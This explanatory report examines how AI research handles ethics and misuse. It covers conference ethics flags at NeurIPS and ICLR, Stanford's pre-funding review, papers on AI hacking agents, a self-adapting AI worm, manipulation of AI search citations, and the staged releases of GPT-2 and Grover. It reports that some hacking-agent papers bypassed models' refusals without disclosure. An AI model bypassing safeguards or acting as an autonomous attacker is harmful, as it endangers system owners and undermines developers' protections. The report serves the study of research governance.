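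These nine papers were about 3% of those flagged. The eight conditional acceptances are the clearest cases of ethics review causing a change, since the authors had to satisfy the organisers to get published, but the organisers did not list the changes, so some may have been extra paragraphs. The organisers also reported that some other authors had made significant improvements, but did not say how many. Authors replied to only 31% of the 452 ethics reviews.

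NeurIPS has continued to reject few papers on ethical grounds. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) confirmed ethical issues in 31 papers from the datasets and benchmarks track and called 25 of them serious. They considered only four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. NeurIPS (2026) has invited authors to revise and resubmit even papers it rejected for gross violations of its Code of Ethics.

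### Tracing papers after rejection

NeurIPS accepted only 16% of the papers that reviewers flagged in 2021, so most authors who received a flag never had to meet a condition. To find out what such authors do next, Nishi and colleagues used ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews. They searched 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and 185,194 reviews for ticked ethics boxes and found 2,498 flagged papers, all from 2022 or later because their 2021 data did not include flags. Of these papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

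Next, the researchers searched a large database of publications for later versions of the papers. They looked for similar titles, names and terms, because authors often change the title, the abstract or even the list of co-authors. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers, and confirmed 446 as later versions of the same project. For each of these, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

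| Change relevant to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Authors changed methods, procedures or both in 76 papers (17%). Some added safety evaluations or checks for data leakage, and others removed information that identified people or obtained approval from an ethics board. Methods include data, models and experiments. Procedures include consent, oversight and the terms on which others can get the data or code, so restricting access to a model over a concern about misuse would count as a change in procedures.

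The "mainly wording" category covers new passages on limitations or harms, and more modest claims. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that such edits can improve a paper, but don't count them as changes to the research. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent. They did not report how often two of them gave the same paper the same label, so the boundaries between the categories may be less clear than the counts make them look.

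### Promises made during review

To understand why so few authors changed their research, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and partly conceded it, but left the concessions out of the later version. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to incentives. During the discussion period, a reviewer who likes an author's reply can raise the paper's score. After a rejection, that reviewer has no further say, and the next conference will appoint different reviewers, who may never learn of the concern.

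Data from NeurIPS suggest that an author who drops a change promised during ethics review probably won't face the same objection at the next conference. In 2021 the organisers sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. At that rate, a second committee would repeat about 13% of the first committee's flags.

Authors may also have concluded that ethics had little to do with the rejection. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a higher score than the reviewers who didn't. An author with limited time would reasonably deal with the technical complaints first. Other authors may have dropped a concession because they never thought the criticism was right.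 In several rebuttals, authors treated it as a disagreement about disciplinary conventions.

The researchers invited 25 authors to be interviewed, and three agreed. The first described the later version as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics, and thought peer review existed "mostly to filter out papers". The second had cut a topic that reviewers kept returning to, rewritten the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. Despite these changes, this author called the central criticism "really about my presentation". The third rewrote the abstract and introduction, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

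None of the three said the flag had changed the direction of their research. Three volunteers can't represent everyone who received one. The second interview does show how comparing versions of a paper can mislead, since someone who saw only the two texts might think the new round of labelling was a response to ethical criticism.

Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and state whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the issue afresh. Reviewers may mark down a paper if they know that another conference rejected it. ICML's organisers ran an experiment on this risk with 134 junior reviewers, described in AIhub's *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer review process* (2020). To try to avoid the problem, Nishi and colleagues propose hiding the earlier reviews, scores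 and venue from the people who judge the paper's technical merit.

### How much the 17% can tell us about misuse

The 17% covers every kind of ethical concern, and Nishi and colleagues do not give a separate figure for misuse. Of the 25 papers they read closely, only four involved harmful applications. Most flags at other conferences also concern something other than misuse. Reviewers for the main track of NeurIPS in 2023 flagged 395 papers, 76 of them (19%) for inappropriate applications and impact. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, FAccT (2025), had 45 flagged papers, most commonly because a study of human subjects did not mention ethics board review. According to an attendee's account in CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall*, the legality of data was the largest category at ICLR that year, ahead of misuse and privacy.

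If 19% of the 446 papers had flags for harmful applications, that would be about 85 papers, and the research may have changed in anywhere from none to 76 of them. The lower end seems more likely, because several of the changes that Nishi and colleagues list, such as obtaining consent and removing identifying details, address problems with data or human subjects, which often have a standard solution. A voice-cloning method that is useful to fraudsters because it works well is much harder to fix.

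Some flags were probably mistaken, in which case the authors were right to change nothing. When two ethics reviewers assessed a flagged paper at NeurIPS in 2021, both saw no ethical issue about 35% of the time. Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were poorly presented. If 35% of the flags on the 446 ICLR papers were also unfounded, and no author acted on those, the 76 changes would come from about 290 papers with a real problem. The rate of change would then be 26% instead of 17%, which is still low.

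Many of the authors may also have received nothing beyond one reviewer's comment. In 2023 the organisers of ICLR screened 190 flagged papers, and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 of them in detail. They gave priority to papers that averaged more than 4.5 out of 10, so papers heading for rejection were the least likely to get a specialist's opinion. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of a flag than of a full ethics review.

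### Changes without a known cause

Authors who changed something after a flag may have done so for another reason, such as a technical reviewer's request, a new co-author or the rules of the next conference. In six of the 25 papers that Nishi and colleagues examined closely, the practice that seemed new was already in place before the flag. For example, a team might have had ethics approval all along and mentioned it only in the second version.

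The study could also miss some of the strongest effects. Nishi and colleagues found no later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. If a flag led authors to give up a dangerous project, their paper would be among these 1,411, and the researchers acknowledge that they may therefore have underestimated the influence of flags.

The figures do set limits on the share of the 1,857 papers that authors changed or abandoned because of a flag. At one extreme, all 76 changes would have happened anyway and nobody abandoned a project over a flag, which makes the share 0%. At the other, flags caused all 76 changes and also ended all 1,411 missing projects:

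(76 + 1,411) ÷ 1,857 = 80%

The remaining 370 papers can't count towards the total, because their authors published a later version without changing the relevant methods or procedures.

Neither extreme is believable. Some of the missing papers were probably under anonymous review elsewhere, and the search may have overlooked others. Of the 2,498 flags, 1,100 came from the 2026 conference, and those papers had little time to reappear before the study came out that September. Many authors must have given up because reviewers found technical faults.

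The estimate depends mostly on how many authors abandoned their projects because of the flag. If flags caused half of the 76 changes and also ended 5% of the missing projects, the share would be about 6%. If they ended 20% instead, it would be about 17%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has surveyed the researchers whose papers are missing.

Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers at NeurIPS in 2021, compared with 20% of all submissions. The flags may have prompted some of these withdrawals, but flagged papers may also have been weaker to begin with.

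The 80% limit applies only to what happened after a paper was flagged. Some researchers may have avoided a risky project or added safeguards before submission because they expected reviewers to object. Comparing two versions of a paper or counting rejections can't detect these decisions.

### Review before funding at Stanford

Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to review ethics before authors collect their data and run their experiments. Stanford University has tried something similar since 2020. Researchers there must complete an ethics review process before they receive a grant from the university's institute for AI. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who designed the process and run it, describe it in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021).

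Applicants send a short statement with their proposal, in which they identify the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, set out principles for reducing those risks, and explain how the research design will follow them. The institute first selects proposals on merit. A panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and history then reads and comments on those selected. The panel can ask for changes, suggest collaborators or request a conversation, and it repeats this until it is ready to make a recommendation. Outright rejection is rare. The researchers cover ethical issues in their annual grant reports.

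In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. All the applicants for large grants and 29% of those for small ones went through at least one further round with the panel. Dual use was among the concerns the panel raised most often. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Many also wanted more guidance on how to think about the effects of their work.

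This 58% and the 17% at ICLR measure different things. The Stanford researchers reported their own impression of the review's influence, which might have been a minor adjustment, whereas Nishi and colleagues looked for visible changes in papers. ICLR authors might also have reported an influence if asked during the discussion period, when many were making concessions. The Stanford researchers had reason to be polite about a process that controlled their funding, although their interviewers came from outside the panel and the grant programme.

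Still, the design has advantages for dealing with misuse, because the review comes early enough to affect the research and researchers can't avoid the panel's questions by submitting to another conference. By November 2024 the process had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. "Motivated misuse" came up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects. By comparison, 14% of sampled NeurIPS impact statements from 2021 mentioned malicious users, but the two figures cover different projects.

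One team planned to build a program that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic, much like the software at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. The researchers realised from the examples in the statement form that someone could use the program to find poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was too little for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The team then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The panel later developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

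In this case the form prompted the researchers to think of misuse, and the panel pushed them to go further. Stanford HAI does not say whether they built a different tool. The process would be hard to extend to a whole field, since the panel handled 41 proposals in a year when NeurIPS received more than 9,000 papers.

### How an experiment could isolate the effect

Trends over time are much weaker evidence than an experiment because the review process can change too. The share of NeurIPS submissions with an ethics flag fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. The ethics chairs took this and a similar fall among dataset papers as signs that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But they had also begun to require main-track reviewers to name the area of concern. In 2022, 80 of the 362 flagged main-track papers had no area named. If those 80 are excluded, the main-track rate rose from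 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023.

Organisers could isolate the effect of an ethics flag by randomly dividing flagged papers into two groups. Authors in one group would see the ethical comments at once, while those in the other would see only the technical reviews until the study ended. Assessors who didn't know which group a paper was in would compare the later versions, and every author would report whether the project had continued. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would be due to the comments. Organisers would have to exempt serious concerns, because it would be wrong to withhold a warning about a real danger, so the results would apply only to milder cases.

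A study comparing flagged with unflagged papers would need a large sample. If 10% of authors would make a relevant change without a flag and 17% would with one, organisers would need to trace about 370 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Nishi and colleagues could trace only 24% of rejected or withdrawn papers. At that rate, the study would need about 3,100 such papers, far more than the 1,857 that ICLR produced in five years. Asking authors for later versions of their papers would be more practical than searching for them.

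Researchers could also use existing data, since chance affects who reviews a paper. In 2021, 97% of the flagged papers at NeurIPS were flagged by only one reviewer, so whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who reviewed it. Some reviewers presumably flag more often than others. A study could compare papers that happened to get such reviewers with similar papers that didn't, without hiding anything from anyone. The comparison would be misleading if reviewers who flag often also differ in other ways, such as by asking for more experiments.

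An experiment on impact statements would have to start before the research begins. A funder could randomly assign applicants to write no statement, to write one that nobody reviews, or to write one and discuss it with a panel. Stanford's process combines writing and discussion, so its results can't show which matters. The funder should compare what the groups do, such as what data they use and on what terms they release a model, because the groups that write statements will have more to say about risk.

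The proposal to disclose earlier flags would be the easiest to test. Conferences could require disclosure for a random half of resubmissions and announce this before the first round of review. If Nishi and colleagues are right about incentives, authors who know that the next conference will learn of a flag should keep more of the promises they made to the first conference.

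## How authors of papers on AI hacking agents handle misuse

Unlike researchers who develop a general training method, those who build an AI agent that breaks into computers can't say they don't know what people will use it for. These agents have a legitimate use in penetration testing, where an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. But anyone who obtains an agent can direct it at a system whose owner never agreed. If researchers neglect misuse mainly because it is hard to foresee, we would expect papers on these agents to deal with it well.

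*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers on AI hacking agents from 2023 to 2026. Authors recognised dual use in 57% of the papers but reported a concrete mitigation in only 15%.

### How Happe and Cito chose and coded the papers

Papers were included if their main contribution was a system in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks, and if the authors had tested it. Systems that wait for a person to approve each command also counted. Benchmarks, industry threat reports and chatbots that only give advice did not.

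Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in June 2026 and found 215 candidate papers, of which 35 qualified. Scopus covers preprints poorly, and this field has many, so they also screened 186 papers that cite either of two early, influential papers, and added 19 more.

Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven points, drawn from the 2026 rules of security conferences and the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. Happe coded every paper and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers with the same codebook, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

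They wrote five of the 54 papers themselves, including one of the two they used as starting points. Excluding these five would make little difference to the main results. Even if all five recognised dual use, 53% of the other 49 would have done so too, and between 6% and 16% of the 49 would have a concrete mitigation.

A bigger limitation is that Happe and Cito could code only what the papers reported. An author who privately warned a software company but left this out of the paper looks the same as one who did nothing. Some papers are only three or four pages long, which leaves little room to discuss ethics. Happe and Cito therefore treat a missing item as a gap in reporting, not as evidence of misconduct.

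### Recognition without mitigation

Authors mentioned misuse in 31 of the 54 papers on hacking agents (57%). In 19 of those they gave a concrete example of misuse or its effects, and in the other 12 they only mentioned the possibility. By comparison, authors mentioned malicious users in about 5% of all papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2021. Authors write about misuse more when it is obvious, but they still didn't mention it in 23 of the papers on hacking agents.

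All the authors named someone who would benefit from their work. The most common benefit, cited in 39 papers (72%), was easing the shortage of penetration testers or making security testing more widely available. The same benefit could enable misuse, because an agent that lets a small company test its network without experts could also let a criminal without expertise attack that network. Only 17 papers listed attackers among the parties affected.

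Happe and Cito counted three kinds of step as a concrete mitigation:

- telling the company responsible about a security flaw, or about a way around a model's safeguards
- withholding or restricting the code for security reasons
- giving defenders advice specific to attackers who use language models

Eight papers reported at least one mitigation. The definition of a mitigation may be too strict, because it excludes general advice, such as how to harden a system. Such advice would help against the agents' attacks, which were mostly well known. Counting it raises the number of papers with a mitigation to 18 (33%). Happe and Cito also tried the much more generous assumption that everyone who didn't mention releasing code was withholding it to prevent misuse. Even then, 16 papers had no mitigation.

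Papers that recognised the potential for misuse seem more likely to give advice about it. Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 16 (52%) offered general advice or a concrete mitigation and 15 offered neither. Among the remaining papers, 9% offered one or the other. Concrete mitigations appeared in 23% of the papers that recognised dual use and 4% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

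Yet in 49 papers (91%) the authors described how they protected the experiment, for instance by running the agent on an isolated network or having a person approve its actions. These measures keep the agent from accidentally attacking the wrong computer during the research, but they don't prevent misuse by someone who downloads the code and removes the restrictions. The sandbox that Cai and colleagues used had the same limitation. Researchers also have self-interested reasons to contain an agent, since an escape would clearly be their fault and their university's network might be the first to be damaged. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of concern about misuse.

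Few authors considered how the risk would change over time. Happe and Cito point out that an agent's potential for harm grows as the language models behind it improve, even if its authors do no further work. In nine papers the authors discussed the effect of future models, mostly as a source of better performance. They acknowledged in only two that abuse could also become more effective.

Researchers also treated flaws in AI models differently from flaws in other software. Only one paper reported a new conventional vulnerability, and its authors had told the vendor. In nine papers (17%), researchers deliberately bypassed a language model's built-in refusals, but none of these papers mentions telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see such bypasses as a by-product of the work rather than a finding worth reporting. They want a custom for disclosing flaws in model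 safeguards, similar to those that security researchers have developed over years for software flaws. Three papers do mention warning developers about dangerous capabilities that the researchers had observed.

### Why papers that released code mentioned dual use more often

Happe and Cito found that papers that shared their methods recognised dual use more often than papers that withheld them, though one might expect authors who worry about misuse to keep their code private. Half of the papers came with public code or printed the instructions that make a model carry out attacks, and 70% of these recognised dual use. Among the other half, which Happe and Cito counted as withholding, 44% did.

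In 23 of the 27 papers in the second group, the authors did not say whether others could get the code. In the other four, they withheld or restricted it for security reasons. Only these four papers included a concrete mitigation, and in three of them the authors also recognised dual use.

| What authors did about code and prompts | Papers | Recognised dual use |
|---|---|---|
| Released code or printed prompts | 27 | 19 (70%) |
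| Withheld or restricted code for security reasons | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Said nothing about availability | 23 | 9 (39%) |

The low figure for the withholding group thus comes from the papers that don't mention availability. Authors who addressed availability usually addressed misuse too, whether they released or withheld their material. Deciding to publish a hacking tool may prompt people to justify it, or some authors may write more thoroughly about everything. The type of paper could also matter. Material was released for 68% of the 19 preprints, against 40% of the 35 papers from Scopus, and discussions of ethics were about one and a half times as common in the preprints.

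The sample is too small to settle whether recognising dual use is linked to releasing the work. Even with no link, a gap as large as the one between 70% and 44% would turn up about one time in ten. But many authors who recognised dual use still released their work (19 of 31). Some may have judged that openness would help defenders more than attackers, but only four of the 54 papers explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision.

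### What the main security conferences require

The organisers of the largest security research conferences have rewritten their ethics rules in recent years. The table compares four of these conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

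| Conference in 2026 | Ethics section | Harm from publishing the work | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Compulsory | Authors list harms, mitigated or not, and justify publication | Compulsory, unless authors explain why not |
| IEEE S&P | Compulsory, but can consist of the word "None" | Specific rules only for vulnerabilities | Strongly encouraged |
| ACM CCS | Compulsory if the paper raises concerns | As at USENIX | Expected, unless authors justify the omission |
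| NDSS | Optional | Authors must anticipate and address it | Strongly encouraged |

All four conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX has the strictest rules. Authors must consider everyone whom the research or its publication could affect, and explain separately why they decided to do the work and why they decided to publish it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) is meant to help researchers identify those people. USENIX's organisers warn that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice. They also say that it isn't enough for authors to have approval from a university ethics board or to point out that earlier researchers did something similar. In its *Call for Papers*, ACM CCS adopts the USENIX guidelines for papers that raise concerns.

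Most of the 54 papers would have failed these requirements. Only 20 had the separate ethics section that USENIX and IEEE require. The comparison is somewhat unfair, and more useful as a baseline for judging later papers, because most of the papers predate the rules and only two appeared at any of the six security conferences whose rules Happe and Cito examined. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will get authors to mitigate the harms they recognize, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing who might be harmed. They would rather have conferences ask authors which concrete steps prevent the harm and how much of it they accept.

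The rules on sharing code could make more difference, although their purpose is to help others check results. At USENIX and CCS in 2026, the 23 silent papers would have had to include a statement of where their code was or why it could not be shared. One reason USENIX accepts for withholding code is the risk that someone will use an attack before defences are in place. Otherwise it presses authors hard to release their code. According to secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who fail to comply face immediate rejection, even after their paper has been accepted.

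USENIX has made the ethics section optional again for its 2027 conference, though it strongly encourages one and still requires the statement about code. The organisers expect most research to need little ethical analysis, and want authors and reviewers to concentrate on work with new or substantial risks. They can still ask authors for more information and reject papers on ethical grounds. But researchers who build a hacking agent must now explain why they keep their code private and not why they release it, even though releasing a tool that strangers can misuse needs more justification than withholding it.

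### How security researchers see the rules

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied how these rules developed and what researchers think of them. They analysed 99 calls for papers from the same four conferences and interviewed ten junior researchers and ten senior ones, most of whom had chaired a conference's programme committee. They also searched accepted papers for words related to ethics, which were largely absent until the late 2000s but appeared in 22.3% of papers by 2024.

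Much of the debate they describe concerned harm done during research. Early arguments were about studies of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and leaked personal data. Later, researchers caused an outcry by submitting deliberately flawed code to the widely used Linux operating system without its developers' consent. This history may help explain why researchers who write about hacking agents so reliably describe their isolated test networks but say so little about later misuse. The interviewees did mention both harm during research and harm from publishing, such as disclosing an unknown vulnerability.

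USENIX made the ethics section compulsory in 2025. In the first submission cycle it rejected more than 20% of papers, mainly because they lacked the section. One programme chair told the interviewers that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". The argument for requiring the section from everyone is that researchers who write the most troubling papers often don't realise that ethics applies to them. More than half of the interviewees said writing the section helped them reflect, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference.

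Other interviewees had put little thought into complying. Two junior researchers said they copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared this with strict password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords. Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines from year to year. One interviewee knew of a paper that one leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

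Several interviewees suggested a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, to give the section more structure and prevent rejections over formalities. Three junior interviewees would have liked to consult a conference's ethics committee before doing their research. Some senior interviewees thought this would take too much of the committees' time, and two recalled an earlier advice service that had closed because few people used it.

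Twenty interviews are too few to tell how common any of these views are, but the admissions of copying are a reason to look in an ethics section for decisions that went against the authors' own interests, such as withholding code they could have published.

### Restricting access to an AI worm

For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. Their worm uses an AI model to adapt to each computer it reaches, and they tested it on an isolated network. They discuss dual use before the preprint's introduction, so that readers first learn about the risk and the details the paper leaves out.

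Before posting their paper on a computer worm, the researchers sought advice from several offices at their university and informed parts of the Canadian government. They say these conversations affected what they published and how they plan to control access. They removed parts of the method, details of the software and some information about the experiments. For each detail, they considered whether other researchers could still understand the threat without it. During the project, they had also decided not to add features that would help the worm hide, unless these were necessary to show that the threat was real.

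Only the research team has the code for now. The university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request it for defensive work, subject to an agreement on how they use it. Guan and colleagues plan to publish the test environment so that others can evaluate defences without having the worm. This arrangement is more careful than publishing or withholding everything, because different people need different parts of the work. Until the vetting process exists, however, outside researchers can't examine the code behind an alarming result.

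The researchers cite the USENIX guidelines for 2026 as an example of the standards they followed, and their discussion covers most of what those guidelines require. They conclude that the benefits of the work outweigh its risks, since governments and defenders need evidence that such worms are possible. They discuss the risks much more briefly, with one sentence on the damage criminals could do with the methods and no estimate of how much the redacted paper would still help a skilled attacker. Redaction also can't hide the main finding that such a worm works, and knowing this might encourage someone to build one.

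### Three reasons for publishing research on AI search

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published more of their findings and explained why. They measured how outsiders can influence the sources that AI search services cite. The paper is due to appear at NDSS in 2027, where an ethics section is optional, but it includes a long one that ends with an assessment of dual use.

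The researchers acknowledge that manipulators could use their method, but give three reasons for publishing. First, companies already sell this kind of influence. Second, the measurements are probably more useful to defenders, who need them to set priorities, than to manipulators, who can already buy the know-how. Third, without the measurements, researchers, developers and policymakers could not judge how serious the problem is.

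The first reason resembles the claim, common in interviews, that bad actors don't need the researcher's work, but these researchers checked. They found 13 companies advertising such services and bought one company's service for $14, which produced a result in an AI search service within an hour. As they admit, one purchase doesn't show how well the industry performs overall, but it does show that the capability was for sale.

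The paper may still help manipulators. The researchers compared approaches systematically, and a company selling such services might find the comparison useful. Their second reason depends on defenders gaining more from the paper than manipulators do. They consider this likely, but they haven't tested it or the defences they suggest. The third reason is a good argument for telling the affected companies and policymakers, but the researchers could have done that privately. It supports a public paper mainly because independent researchers also need the evidence.

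The researchers published their work but took two steps to limit misuse. They reported their findings to all ten search services they studied, six of which acknowledged the reports. They also withheld the templates they used to generate content, along with any other tool that would make misuse easier. They may release summary measurements after further review. Withholding the templates won't stop a determined manipulator if the know-how is already for sale, but it avoids giving everyone else a free version.

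## How developers decide whether to release a model

The researchers who studied AI search could publish their findings and keep their templates private. Developers of a new AI model have a harder choice, because legitimate users and criminals often both want the model itself. Several developers have explained in detail what misuse they feared, what evidence they gathered and what they held back. Later events show how accurate some of their judgements were.

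### GPT-2's release in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that OpenAI's staff feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

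OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model even though it knew that other researchers could reproduce it. It hoped to limit who could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Its evidence of danger was mostly the quality of the text the model generated. Staff had chosen the published samples by hand, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit the model produced a reasonable sample only about half the time. The announcement included no test of whether readers believed the text.

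In May 2019, OpenAI switched from withholding the full GPT-2 model to releasing progressively larger versions (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

| 2019 | Parameters in the new public version | A reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
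| August | 774 million | Monitoring had found useful applications and no attempts at misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found it only slightly more credible than the previous version |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared the unreleased versions with outside partners, which by August included four research institutions. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist probably would. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute later showed that it could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

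OpenAI wrote in August that such findings made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", yet it released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in the same post. It seems to have given a lot of weight to what other developers could do. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. According to OpenAI, nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2, but by the end of the month Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, had made an open-source recreation.

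In November OpenAI reported how credible people found each version, out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small last increase, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. But the increase was small partly because OpenAI had already released the 774-million version. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version, which was the public model until August, and that increase is more than four times as large. If developers compare each version only with the previous one, every decision in a staged release can look safe, however much the risk grows overall.

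When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and the GPT-3 paper reported much the same the next year. But the developer of a downloadable model can't see what people do with it on their own computers, so OpenAI could mainly find people who talked about misuse or got caught.

### What GPT-2's critics said and what OpenAI learned later

Many machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making its work harder to check, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms, even if this model was not very dangerous. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before publication, and that headlines about a "robot apocalypse" followed.

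Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, made the most developed case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that restricting access may be the only protection against the first kind, but that deception becomes much less effective once people know it is possible. Photoshop, in his view, did little lasting damage because everyone learned to distrust pictures. He also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous, since even the story used to showcase it contradicted itself by describing unicorns with one horn and then four.

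Zhang's argument applies to some of OpenAI's fears better than others. Readers who know that fake articles exist may trust a suspicious story less, but that knowledge doesn't make spam more expensive to send. Distrust also does harm if people stop believing true reports. Zhang accepted a short delay for particularly dangerous deceptive technologies, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, challenged the widespread belief that access to AI is good in itself.

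Opinions were still divided in August. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little in this case because others could easily copy the work, but might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called it "a useful experiment".

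OpenAI learned more about misuse from GPT-3, which it offered from June 2020 through an online service instead of as a download, so it could review customers' intended uses and cut off their access. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI wrote that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected or had expected to be less common. Examples included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

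OpenAI's staff had correctly listed spam as a possible misuse in February 2019, but they had given more attention to political disinformation. Because of this focus, they limited the length of GPT-3's output, fearing long misleading articles, but a pilot study found that such limits had little effect on violations. They came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be a bigger risk. Serious propagandists may also have avoided a service that monitored them, so the cases OpenAI caught can't show how common disinformation was elsewhere.

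A staged release also depends on good security. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights afterwards. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Grover and the case for releasing a generator of fake news

In May 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model that writes news articles on request. Like OpenAI, they feared machine-written propaganda, but they concluded that defenders needed the generator. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) showed that the threat was real. Human raters gave existing propaganda articles an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and 2.42 after Grover rewrote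 them.

Grover's developers trained the model to recognise its own articles, and it distinguished them from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the next-best detector. A text generator leaves subtle statistical traces in its choice of words, and a model of the same design seems best at detecting them. The researchers argued that if developers kept their generators private, there would be little defence against people who built their own.

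Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student and the paper's first author, gave further reasons in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). Zellers argued that the immediate danger was limited because a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to direct the model. The largest version also cost only about $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could afford to build a bigger one.

The detection results support this case less strongly than they first appear to, because the 92% accuracy is for a detector as large as the generator. When the generator was larger than the detector, accuracy fell to about 80% or lower. The smallest version of Grover had only 70% accuracy in detecting the largest version's articles, compared with 50% for guessing. If a serious adversary would train a bigger model, as Zellers expected, the published detector would be least accurate against the adversaries he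 feared most.

The 92% accuracy came from a test with equal numbers of human and machine articles. A detector that accurate would still raise many false alarms on a website where machine-written articles are rare. Suppose only 1% of a site's 10,000 articles are machine-written, and the detector is wrong about 8% of each kind. It would catch 92 of the 100 machine-written articles but also flag 792 genuine ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. Gagiano, Kim and colleagues later found, in *Robustness Analysis of Grover for Machine-Generated News Detection*, that small changes to an article could also make Grover misjudge it. Moderators could still have used Grover to decide which articles to check first, but they could not have relied on it alone.

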